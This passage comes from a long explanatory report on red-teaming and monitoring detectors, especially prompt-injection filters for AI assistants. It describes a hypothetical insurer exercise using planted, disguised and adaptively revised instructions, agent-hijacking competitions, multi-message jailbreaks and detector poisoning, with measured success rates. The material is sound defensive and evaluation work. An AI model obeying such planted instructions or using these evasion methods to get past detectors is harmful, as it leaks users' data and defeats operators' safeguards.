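2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers gather information about the system and its defences, for instance by inferring which model it uses from how it refuses requests.
3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, add known threats to the map and turn it into a test plan.
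4. **Exploitation.** They carry out the attacks, including jailbreaks, data poisoning and model copying.
5. **Persistence and escalation.** They check whether an attack can outlast a single chat session or lead to actions that should be off limits.
6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** They measure what data was exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. **Evaluation and reporting.** They score the results in a way that others can reproduce.
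8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** They turn successful attacks into tests and detection rules.

Much of this guidance would also work for a malware or spam detector. Persistence seems less relevant, since a classifier usually treats each item separately and has no conversation to corrupt. The exception is a detector that retrains on its own labels, because a missed item can then affect later versions.

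The manual's metrics include attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed), recall, false-positive rate and pass@k, which usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A low success rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attack that works only 3% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Recall and false-positive rate need to be labelled as describing either the application's filter or the automatic check that decides whether an attack worked. Recall on attacks chosen by testers does not measure recall on live traffic, just as seeded positives measure only the kinds of item an operator has planted.

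Testers must also pair each confirmed exploit with what NeuralTrust calls a "defensive detection artifact". The successful attack becomes a regression test, which engineers rerun whenever they change the system, and the team that monitors live traffic gets a rule for detecting it. This is useful because a report alone doesn't stop the attack from working again. But rerunning the same attack can't show whether the fix works more generally, so testers should keep some variations out of both the rule and the training data.

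New rules also cause false alarms. On a service with a million items a day, a rule that wrongly flags 0.01% of them adds about 100 false alarms a day. Twenty such rules could add 2,000, increasing the detector's false alarms on the imaginary day by a fifth.

The attacks in the manual's appendix include NeuralTrust's own jailbreak, which gradually wears down a model's safety filters over several messages. NeuralTrust sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest, but the example exposes a gap in many tests. A filter that scores each message separately may flag none of them, and the jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues left out attacks of this kind.

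The manual was a draft open for public comment when NeuralTrust announced its contribution on July 1, 2026. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page lists the manual as Version 1.0 and doesn't mention a final edition, so testers who adopt it should record which copy they used.

### Votes and incidents in the Top 10

The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications is a guide to priorities, not a test procedure. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which contained enough detail to sort by type of risk. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project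 leaders kept the incident share low so that one unusual year couldn't override the vote.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the changes since the previous edition.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
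| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and finds text) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, so a weighted average of its two ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked about equally high on both measures, so its average would be close to 2, which would have put it first. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, with prompt injection far enough ahead in the vote to make up for its low incident count.

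OWASP attributes that low count to defenders' efforts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes this passage: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further and takes low counts as a sign that the defences are working.

Incident records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, such as a planted instruction that makes an assistant leak a document without anyone finding out. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they do notice. A short list of incidents could therefore mean either that defences are effective or that attacks are going undetected, just as a fall in a detector's alerts can mean either fewer attacks or more misses.

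Visibility may also help explain the opposite result for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident record. Users can see a false answer, and somebody may later check it, while a successful prompt injection can be designed to show them nothing unusual. Voters may have underestimated misinformation, as Invicti argues, but the gap could also reflect how often each kind of failure is discovered.

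The project leaders mainly advise assuming that attackers will sometimes fool the model and limiting the damage when they do. This makes sense for an application, where engineers can restrict which files or accounts the model can reach. It helps less with a standalone detector, whose only purpose is to avoid being fooled. The closest equivalent for a detector is a second safeguard, such as a temporary hold on large payments or a backup that ransomware can't reach.

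In comments to ReversingLabs, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the advice in principle but worries that companies will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He argues for better feedback, so that a system detects failures quickly and adapts. This is difficult for a detector because its most important failures produce no signal.

### Where classic classifiers fit

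The two red-teaming documents and the Top 10 contain little that helps someone test a conventional malware, spam or fraud classifier. The 2025 *Guide* uses "LLM" for any model that generates new content, such as text, images or actions, so the term doesn't cover a classifier that outputs a score. Its checklists for models, implementation and systems contain nothing about setting a score threshold or about harmful items being rare. The Top 10 doesn't list evasion of a classifier as a risk.

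Some of the ten still matter. Poisoning can affect any detector that learns from data. Unbounded consumption includes heavy querying to copy a model, which can be a step towards evasion. Prompt injection directly threatens a detector built on a language model, because the detector has to process whatever the attacker writes. The *Guide* explicitly includes language models used as classifiers, so a prompt filter built on one needs both an evasion test and a prompt-injection test.

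The appendix to OWASP's Top 10 matches the risks to entries in ATLAS and eight other frameworks, which helps testers find specific attack techniques for a general risk. But a tester who starts with the ten risks could easily overlook Evade AI Model, the ATLAS technique closest to a missed detection.

| | ATLAS | Top 10 for LLM Applications | AI Exchange testing chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of description | An attacker's technique | A risk to an application | A threat, with steps for testing it |
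| Evidence base | Research, exercises and real incidents, with a maturity grade for each technique | Practitioners' votes and incident records | Specialists' judgement and published attacks |
| Use in a test | Choosing attacks to try | Deciding which risks to examine first | Running the test and deciding whether the system passes |

For a fraud detector, a tester could choose techniques from the Predictive AI entries in ATLAS and test them with the AI Exchange procedure. For a chatbot's prompt filter, the tester can also use the manual's method for recording each successful attack and turning it into a new test. In either case, the operator still has to decide how much effort a realistic attacker would make and how many misses are acceptable.

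## How is a red-team exercise against a detector run and scored?

A hypothetical insurance company uses an AI assistant to read the letters, invoices and medical reports customers upload. The assistant summarises them for staff, looks up claims and sends emails. Because a document could contain a prompt injection, a detector scores it first. Documents that score at or above the threshold go to a person, and the assistant never reads them. The company receives 20,000 documents a day. It wants to know how easily an attacker could get a planted instruction past the detector and have the assistant act on it.

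### Permission, goals and the assumed attacker

Before the exercise, the system's owner signs an authorisation that names the testers, the dates, the accounts they may use and the systems they must leave alone. The testers work on a copy of the live system that has the same detector, threshold, assistant and permissions but uses made-up customer records and a test mailbox, so a successful attack leaks no real data. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into 15 steps. Two of them, preparing the test environment and agreeing whom to alert if something goes wrong, come before the team designs any attack.

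*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the exercises of Microsoft's own red team, recommends starting with the harm that could result and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The insurer's team therefore lists 20 goals, each a harmful action by the assistant, such as emailing one customer's record to another person or misstating the value of a claim in a summary. The goals cover three of the risks in OWASP's Top 10: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

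The team also decides what the attacker knows and how often they can try. The most likely attacker is a dishonest customer who can upload documents and see whether the system accepts them. The team allows 100 attempts per goal because it expects staff to notice a customer who uploads more. It also tests a stronger attacker who can see the detector's score. Customers shouldn't have that access, but the test shows how much the detector's security depends on keeping the score secret. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similarly strict test, in which the attacker knows the defence's rules.

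| ATLAS technique | Goal | Access | Attempts | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Cause a harmful action with a known attack | Uploads only | 400 documents, 20 per goal | At most 1% succeed |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Cause one with a disguised known attack | Uploads only | 500 documents, 25 per goal | At most 1% of working documents succeed |
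| Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Cause one with a document prepared on a stand-in detector | Uploads and a public detector | 300 documents, 15 per goal | None succeeds |
| Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003) | Cause one by changing a document by hand after each failure | Uploads and the accept-or-reject result | Up to 100 per goal | At most 2 of 20 goals reached |
| Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Cause one with a program that revises documents automatically | Uploads and the detector's score | Up to 100 per goal | At most 5 of 20 goals reached |

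An attempt succeeds only if the detector fails to flag the document and the assistant then takes the harmful action. The testers also submit 5,000 ordinary harmless documents. The detector may flag at most 1% of these, a rate that would produce about 200 false alarms a day in live traffic. The team fixes the threshold and the pass criteria before testing starts, because otherwise the company could use a low threshold for the attacks and a high one for the harmless documents.

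### Known attacks and fixed test sets

The testers begin with 400 known attacks that work when the detector is switched off. The detector stops all but one.

The testers next give the detector 500 disguised versions. It lets 31 through, or 6.2%, but these may not all be working attacks, because a disguise can ruin a planted instruction as well as hide it. The testers therefore run all 500 documents through the assistant with the detector off, five times each because the assistant's behaviour varies. The instruction never works in 200 of the documents, including 30 of the 31 that got through. The detector therefore missed one of the 300 documents whose instructions worked. The testers keep the other 200 for later exercises, because a newer assistant may follow instructions that this one can't. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often interpret encoded text that smaller ones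 can't.

The detector has now passed both tests, but perhaps only because the attacks resemble those in its training data. For example, in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small language model to recognise injections in artificial prompts. It was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the training pool held back for testing, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

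Akhi then tested the classifier on a set in which 60% of the attacks were of three kinds absent from its training data: disguised text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in languages other than English. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier missed 278 of 811 attacks, or 34%, and wrongly flagged 24 of 418 harmless prompts. When Akhi repeated the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on, 88% of the attacks split into parts, and 18% of those in disguised text.

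Adding 24 disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of the harmless prompts and the remaining disguised and split attacks. Larger models and more training data of the familiar kinds made no consistent difference. But the 24 examples also caused false alarms, which a count of missed attacks alone would not have shown. On a separate set of harmless prompts that contained encoded text, the original classifier was right 92% of the time and the retrained one only 9%. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat all encoding as an attack.

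Some detectors recognise new kinds of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four families of attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions, leaving one family out of training each time. The detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same purpose, which may make an unfamiliar one easier to recognise.

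The choice of test set can also greatly change a published detector's results. Version 2 of a ProtectAI detector caught 79% of the attacks planted inside documents in Akhi's test set. It caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside data in Fomin's collection, which combines 18 datasets.

Fomin also trained classifiers on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. The AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. One likely reason is that classifiers learn to recognise the datasets themselves. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and some datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Testing on an unfamiliar dataset is therefore better than testing on a random sample of the training data, but Fomin warns that it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

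### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the testers see the result for each document and use it to prepare the next one. They stop working on a goal once they reach it. The table gives the insurer's results, counting only the disguised documents that work.

| Test | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Goals reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 1 of 20 | Pass |
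| Disguised attacks | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1 of 20 | Pass |
| Prepared on a stand-in | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 20 | Pass |
| Changed by hand | 1,250 | 10 | 0.8% | 10 of 20 | Fail |
| Revised by a program | 850 | 17 | 2% | 17 of 20 | Fail |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found even larger gaps between fixed and adaptive tests. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were detectors, and the adaptive success rate was above 90% against three of these and 71% against the fourth.

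The automated attack had access to the detectors' scores, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so these figures apply to a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where the adaptive attackers saw only the outcome of each attempt. For each defence, the paper compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small language model and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

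The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested attacks on an AI agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a success rate of 11% for the strongest existing attack and 81% for the strongest attack written for that model. The team developed its attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase doesn't come from fitting attacks to particular tasks.

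The skill and number of the testers also affect the result. In a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while more than 500 competition entrants together succeeded in all of them. The insurer's two or three testers can't match that variety. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another competition, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model.

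Attacks that worked on the more resistant models in that competition often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. If the same holds for detectors, attacks developed on a weak stand-in will often fail against a stronger live detector. The insurer's clean result in the stand-in test may show only that its testers chose a stand-in that was too easy to beat.

Testers can start with simple attacks written by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. Real attackers also tend to prefer simple methods. Microsoft's team uses software to run and repeat many attacks, but relies on people to decide which risks matter and to combine weaknesses in different parts of a system.

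In *Attack Atlas*, an early guide for practitioners, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) noted that there was little advice on testing generative AI in real-world settings, and offered a framework for analysing single-input attacks. Testing only these leaves out attacks spread over several messages or files, and OWASP now recommends testing sequences separately. The insurer's plan has no such test, and its report should list this as a gap.

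### Success per attempt and success per goal

The automated program succeeded in 2% of its attempts but reached 85% of its goals. Both figures are correct, but the one for goals is more useful to a company that could suffer serious harm from a single success. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

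With p at 2% and k at 100, this gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

Attempts are often not independent. If the detector always gives the same document the same score, uploading a blocked document 100 times is no better than uploading it once. An attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, while one whose account the company closes has no chance.

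Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success on half of the goals and no chance on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts per goal will reach only 49% of the goals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for strong prompt injections against that older model. The last column shows the formula's prediction from the rate for one attempt.

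| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences by giving each goal its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. They estimate the shape of this distribution from a small number of attempts, n, and use it to predict the result for a larger number, N:

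success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

A lower α means more goals have a very small chance of success, so extra attempts help less. If attackers reach 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they should reach about 84% in 1,000. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. The formula assumes attempts at the same goal are independent, so it could underestimate an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

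Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Success rates are therefore comparable only at the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first figure was based on the best of 392 responses per goal and the second on a single response. A method that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

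They then tested repetition alone on an older chatbot model. They sent each plain harmful request 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers, and succeeded for 83% of the goals. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Testers who report a sophisticated attack should therefore also report how well a simple one does with the same number of attempts.

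The insurer's testers failed in all 300 attempts with documents prepared on a stand-in. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be about 1% per attempt, giving an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Showing that this chance is below 5% would take about 5,800 attempts without a success. The 300 documents also cover only 20 goals. If all the documents for a goal tend to succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent results, and attackers might reach up to 14% of similar goals.

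These limits apply only to attackers who work the way the testers did. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through in a case where 6,000 attempts had failed.

### Judging the results

If the goal is to make the assistant send an email, testers can tell whether an attack worked just by looking in the test mailbox. A misleading summary is harder to recognise, and reading every summary takes time. Testers often use a language model as a judge, but its mistakes can distort the success rate, just as a labeller's mistakes distort an estimate of prevalence.

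Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first system and counts 30% of failures as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. The difference in measured rates comes entirely from the judge's errors, so they recommend reporting its error rates separately for each system and attack method.

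When successes are rare, most of the successes a judge reports may be false. Suppose the judge reports 30 successes among the 1,250 documents changed by hand, but people who read all 30 confirm only 10. Their check lowers the measured success rate from 2.4% to 0.8%.

The testers also need to check some of the 1,220 reported failures. If they read 300 at random and find no mistakes, the judge could still have overlooked about ten successes, which is as many as the testers confirmed. A check that doesn't depend on a judge, such as comparing the claim value in each summary with the original document, would be more reliable here.

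Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and warn that text written to fool one model can also fool the model judging the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models adequate for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. For medical reports, the insurer may need a doctor to decide whether an altered summary is harmful.

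### Writing the report

The main result for the dishonest customer could read: "Testers working by hand, with no access to the score, reached 10 of 20 goals within 100 attempts per goal. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 1% of harmless documents." The 95% confidence interval for the share of goals reached is 27% to 73%, if the 20 goals are a fair sample of what such an attacker would want. Twenty goals are enough to show that the detector fails the test, but too few to estimate that share precisely.

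The report gives the false-positive rate alongside the success rate because neither is very informative alone. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several types of detector, partly at low false-positive rates, and found that none was best in every setting. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* recommends measuring how much of its ordinary work an AI agent can still do with the defence in place, and how often the defence requires human approval.

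An average success rate across goals can hide the results for the most serious ones. In CAISI's tests on five tasks, the average was 57% on a single attempt and 80% within 25 attempts, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The insurer should therefore list the results for its 20 goals separately, along with how serious each would be if achieved.

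Results can also differ greatly between parts of the same product. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A result from the insurer's document uploads is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that also reads incoming email.

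Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system, the actor (the person the testers imitated), the techniques, the weakness and the impact, with ATLAS codes where possible. In one of the insurer's findings, a dishonest customer (the actor) might use Manual Modification (the technique) to get past a detector trained on too few kinds of document (the weakness) and obtain another person's medical record (the impact). OWASP adds that a report on an AI agent should give the steps to reproduce each finding and how often it recurs.

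### Retesting after a fix

The engineers add the 29 successful documents to the training data and retrain the detector, which now blocks all 29. The testers then try new variations that the engineers have not seen and repeat the adaptive tests with the same number of attempts.

Working by hand, they now reach 5 of 20 goals instead of 10. If the retraining had made no difference, two independent sets of 20 goals would still differ by at least this much about one time in five, so the improvement is uncertain. The team could test more goals to find out, but the detector fails either way because the limit was two goals.

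The retrained detector also flags 125 of the 5,000 harmless documents, or 2.5%. In live traffic, that rate would produce about 500 false alarms a day instead of 200. If the engineers raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%, some of the blocked attacks may get through again, so the testers have to repeat the attacks at the new threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call these repeated rounds of testing and repair "break-fix cycles". They don't expect any number of rounds to make a system completely secure. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, so it helps to record how many attempts each success takes. In the original manual test, the ten successful goals took an average of 25 attempts each. A fix that raised this average to 80 would make fraud much more laborious, even if attackers could still reach the same ten goals within their 100 attempts.

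## How should monitoring and red-team results be used together?

A detector can miss 1% of the harmful items in live traffic and, at the same threshold, 90% of the harmful items a red team has altered to get past it. Both rates can be correct because the first measures performance on whatever attackers sent that day, which may be mostly old and familiar, while the second measures performance against the best efforts of people trying to beat this particular detector.

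To convert between the monitoring and red-team miss rates, an operator would need to know what share of live attacks use methods like the testers'. If the detector misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 90% of attacks prepared the testers' way, the overall miss rate depends on the proportion of each.

| Share of live attacks using the testers' methods | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
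| 10% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 45.5% |

A red-team exercise can't measure what share of live attacks use a method it found, and that share could jump within days if someone publishes the method. A reliable miss rate for live attacks does set an upper limit on the current share. If the detector misses 1% of all live attacks, at most about 1.1% of live attacks can use a method that gets through 90% of the time. But this limit is wrong if the people who label the sample used to estimate the miss rate can't recognise those attacks either.

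A good red-team result doesn't prove that the miss rate is low either, since real attackers may send something the testers never thought of.

Antivirus testers already publish the two kinds of result separately. AV-Comparatives exposed 19 products to threats that were active at the time for its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test July-October 2025* (2025). For its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), it prepared 15 targeted attacks and ran them against eight products, which blocked between 12 and 15 each. The lab describes the targeted test as a supplement to its other tests. Vendors could opt out, so the eight products may be better than average at stopping such attacks. Two products blocked all 15, but their true miss rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 18%.

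### Malware detectors over three years

Improving one of the two figures may barely change the other. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of maintaining seven Android malware classifiers over three years. One was to retrain them every month on 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the classifier's predictions for them were uncertain. Another was adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own detector with altered malware, add the samples it misses to the training data with the correct label, retrain it, and repeat.

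The performance score in the table is F1 on unaltered apps, from 0 to 100, averaged over time with the AUT method described earlier. Attack success is the share of malicious apps that an attacker managed to get past the classifier by altering them. It is measured only on apps that every classifier caught in their original form, which excludes ordinary misses. One attacker knew everything about the classifier, while the other saw only its verdicts and had 20 queries per app.

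| Maintenance | F1 over three years | Attack success, full knowledge | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new labels | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining on new labels and new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

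Monthly retraining nearly doubled F1, which would have satisfied an operator who tracked only that score, but it left the classifiers almost as easy to attack as before. Attack results alone would have favored adversarial training, which did little to help the classifiers keep up with new malware. Combining the two methods brought attack success back up to about 20%, because the monthly updates partly undid the adversarial training. The best results came from attacking the detector again each month and adding the successful attacks to that month's training data. The resulting F1 of 49 was still far below the 80 that the original classifiers averaged in their first month.

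The near-zero attack success rates also depend on the attacker not adapting, since McFadden and colleagues kept the attack programs fixed for all three years. In a separate two-year test of adversarial training, the attacker with full knowledge succeeded 9.9% of the time.

The missed-detection rate and the attack success rate can move in opposite directions. When McFadden and colleagues changed their labelling rule to require four antivirus products to flag an app as malware instead of two, the share of 2022 malware that the classifiers missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. But attack success rose from 78.8% to 94.1% in the main tests of the attacker who saw only verdicts. The stricter rule left out many hard cases, which made detection look better, and it also gave the attacker a better stand-in to practise on.

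Adversarial training doesn't always work this well. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested nine defences on detectors that adapt to new malware each month. One common form of adversarial training brought only marginal gains against attacks that alter the program file itself, and it badly damaged ordinary detection. The undefended detector already resisted those attacks surprisingly well. An operator therefore has to measure both attack resistance and ordinary detection on their own detector.

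### Turning red-team finds into tests

*Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, recommends a feedback loop in which teams review each detection or incident, add new attack patterns to their tests and adjust thresholds where needed. Red-team findings can be added to the same loop. Engineers can use the 29 successful documents from the insurer's exercise as regression tests for every new version. They can also plant some in live traffic as seeded positives to check that the detector still works with its production settings.

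A detector can learn to stop attacks that have already been found without getting better at stopping new ones. McFadden and colleagues tested this by adversarially training a classifier with only half of the available ways to alter an app. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier then succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when allowed to use all the alterations.

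Engineers should therefore keep some finds out of the training data, preferably every find from one method. The insurer could hold back the ten documents that testers changed by hand and train on the other 19. Even if the new version blocks all ten, similar documents could still get past it as much as 26% of the time. Once engineers adjust the detector in response to the ten, those documents are no longer an independent test either.

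Seeds can also mislead if real attackers never use them. Suppose an operator plants 900 copies of past live attacks and 100 attacks found by the red team. The detector misses 9 of the live attacks and 90 of the red-team attacks, so the combined miss rate is 9.9%. Engineers then train the detector on the red-team attacks, and it misses only one of them. The combined miss rate falls to 1%, but the miss rate on live attacks is still 1%, the same as before the training.

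The operator can avoid this by reporting the two groups of seeds separately. A red-team method may still be worth keeping as a regression test even if a search of stored traffic finds nobody using it, since an attacker could adopt it later.

### Choosing the next exercise

Monitoring can help testers decide where to look next. Suppose the insurer's reviewers read a random sample of unflagged documents and find five planted instructions, four of them in scanned medical reports. Five misses are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but they are reason enough to start the next exercise with medical reports. If the pattern turns out to be due to chance, the company has lost a few days of the testers' time.

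A drift alarm needs a quick check before anyone plans a test around it, because the cause may be harmless, such as a garage chain switching to new billing software.

Drift alarms alone aren't enough to decide which red-team exercises to run, because attackers may try to avoid setting them off. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied systems in which analysts inspect the files that look least like the training data. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled the file benign and the drift detector didn't select it for inspection. Some attacks that worked on the classifier did poorly against the drift detector, so the detector is a useful extra check.

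But in most of their experiments, the analysts inspected 500 files from a pool of about 4,100 or 6,200, which is 8% to 12% of the files. Inspecting 8% of the traffic on the imaginary day would mean checking 80,000 items, and with fewer inspections, more attacks would go unseen. Each exercise should therefore leave some time for techniques that have not come up in alarms or sampled misses.

### Retesting after retraining

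Teams should repeat red-team tests after every retraining, because an update meant to fix one problem can bring back another. In the *REPLICANT* experiments, monthly retraining on correctly labelled apps raised the full-knowledge attacker's success rate against hardened classifiers from 0.1% to 19.4%. F1 also rose, so engineers monitoring only F1 would have missed the increased vulnerability.

Software can rerun the saved attacks and the harmless test items on each new version before its release. A full adaptive exercise takes much more work. The insurer's took about 3,000 attempts, which would be impractical for a company that retrains every week. Such a company could repeat the adaptive tests after larger changes, such as a new source of training data, and otherwise at fixed intervals.

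The time between red-team tests matters even if nobody changes the detector. McFadden and colleagues studied malware apps that classifiers caught in their original form. They found that an attacker who saw only the classifiers' verdicts could disguise 70.0% of these apps from the year of the training data, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. An old red-team result may therefore overstate how well the same detector would resist attack today.

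All of these comparisons require the operator to know which version produced each result. OWASP recommends logging the model version with every output and recording each release, rollback and change to the safeguards.

Retraining also gives attackers an opportunity to corrupt the detector. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed in a simulated labelling system that a small number of wrongly labelled files could make malware detectors misclassify 92% of targeted files. Average F1 on ordinary test files fell by at most 0.15 points, so a team that checked only its usual test scores would have released the poisoned detector.

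A useful precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same day's traffic and have people check the items whose verdict changed from harmful to harmless. If 0.05% of a million items changed that way, reviewers would have 500 to read. The comparison won't reveal the poisoning if the attacker waits until after the release to send the targeted file. Engineers should also keep a separate set of items where a mistake would be especially damaging, with labels from a source that outsiders can't influence.

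Correct labels do not fully protect a detector from poisoned training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that analysts label every new training file correctly, but that an attacker can still supply some of those files by uploading them to the shared platforms the defender uses. The risk is greater when a detector retrains on its own labels. *ADAPT*, which proposes such a method for malware, calls defending against targeted poisoning an open challenge.

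### Coverage claims

Companies often summarise their defences with a heatmap of the ATT&CK matrix, in which a green cell marks a technique as "covered". *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined what coverage meant for three commercial security products: Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. A product with 90% coverage had at least one detection rule for 90% of the techniques, but the figure didn't show how many ways of carrying out each technique the rules could detect.

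Coverage fell by half for both Splunk and Elastic when the researchers excluded rules of low or medium severity. The products also rarely labeled the same threat with the same techniques, so two heatmaps can differ even when the rules would catch the same attack. Covering every technique may not be desirable either. None of the three products had rules for 53 of the techniques, and the researchers attributed 21 of these gaps mainly to the ineffectiveness of the available detection methods. A rule added just to fill such a gap could produce many false alarms and catch few attacks.

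A cell can also stay green while its rule gets weaker. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed nine years of changes to a public collection of rules in Sigma, a common format for describing suspicious events in computer logs. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular program or account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

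The rules generally keep their ATT&CK labels when this happens, and nobody checks the labels against what the rules detect. About a quarter of the techniques in the collection had only one rule to detect them, but exclusions lasted just as long in those rules as in the others. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend looking first at broad exclusions that an attacker could satisfy without special privileges.

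MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposes two measures to replace the green cell. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, describes them:

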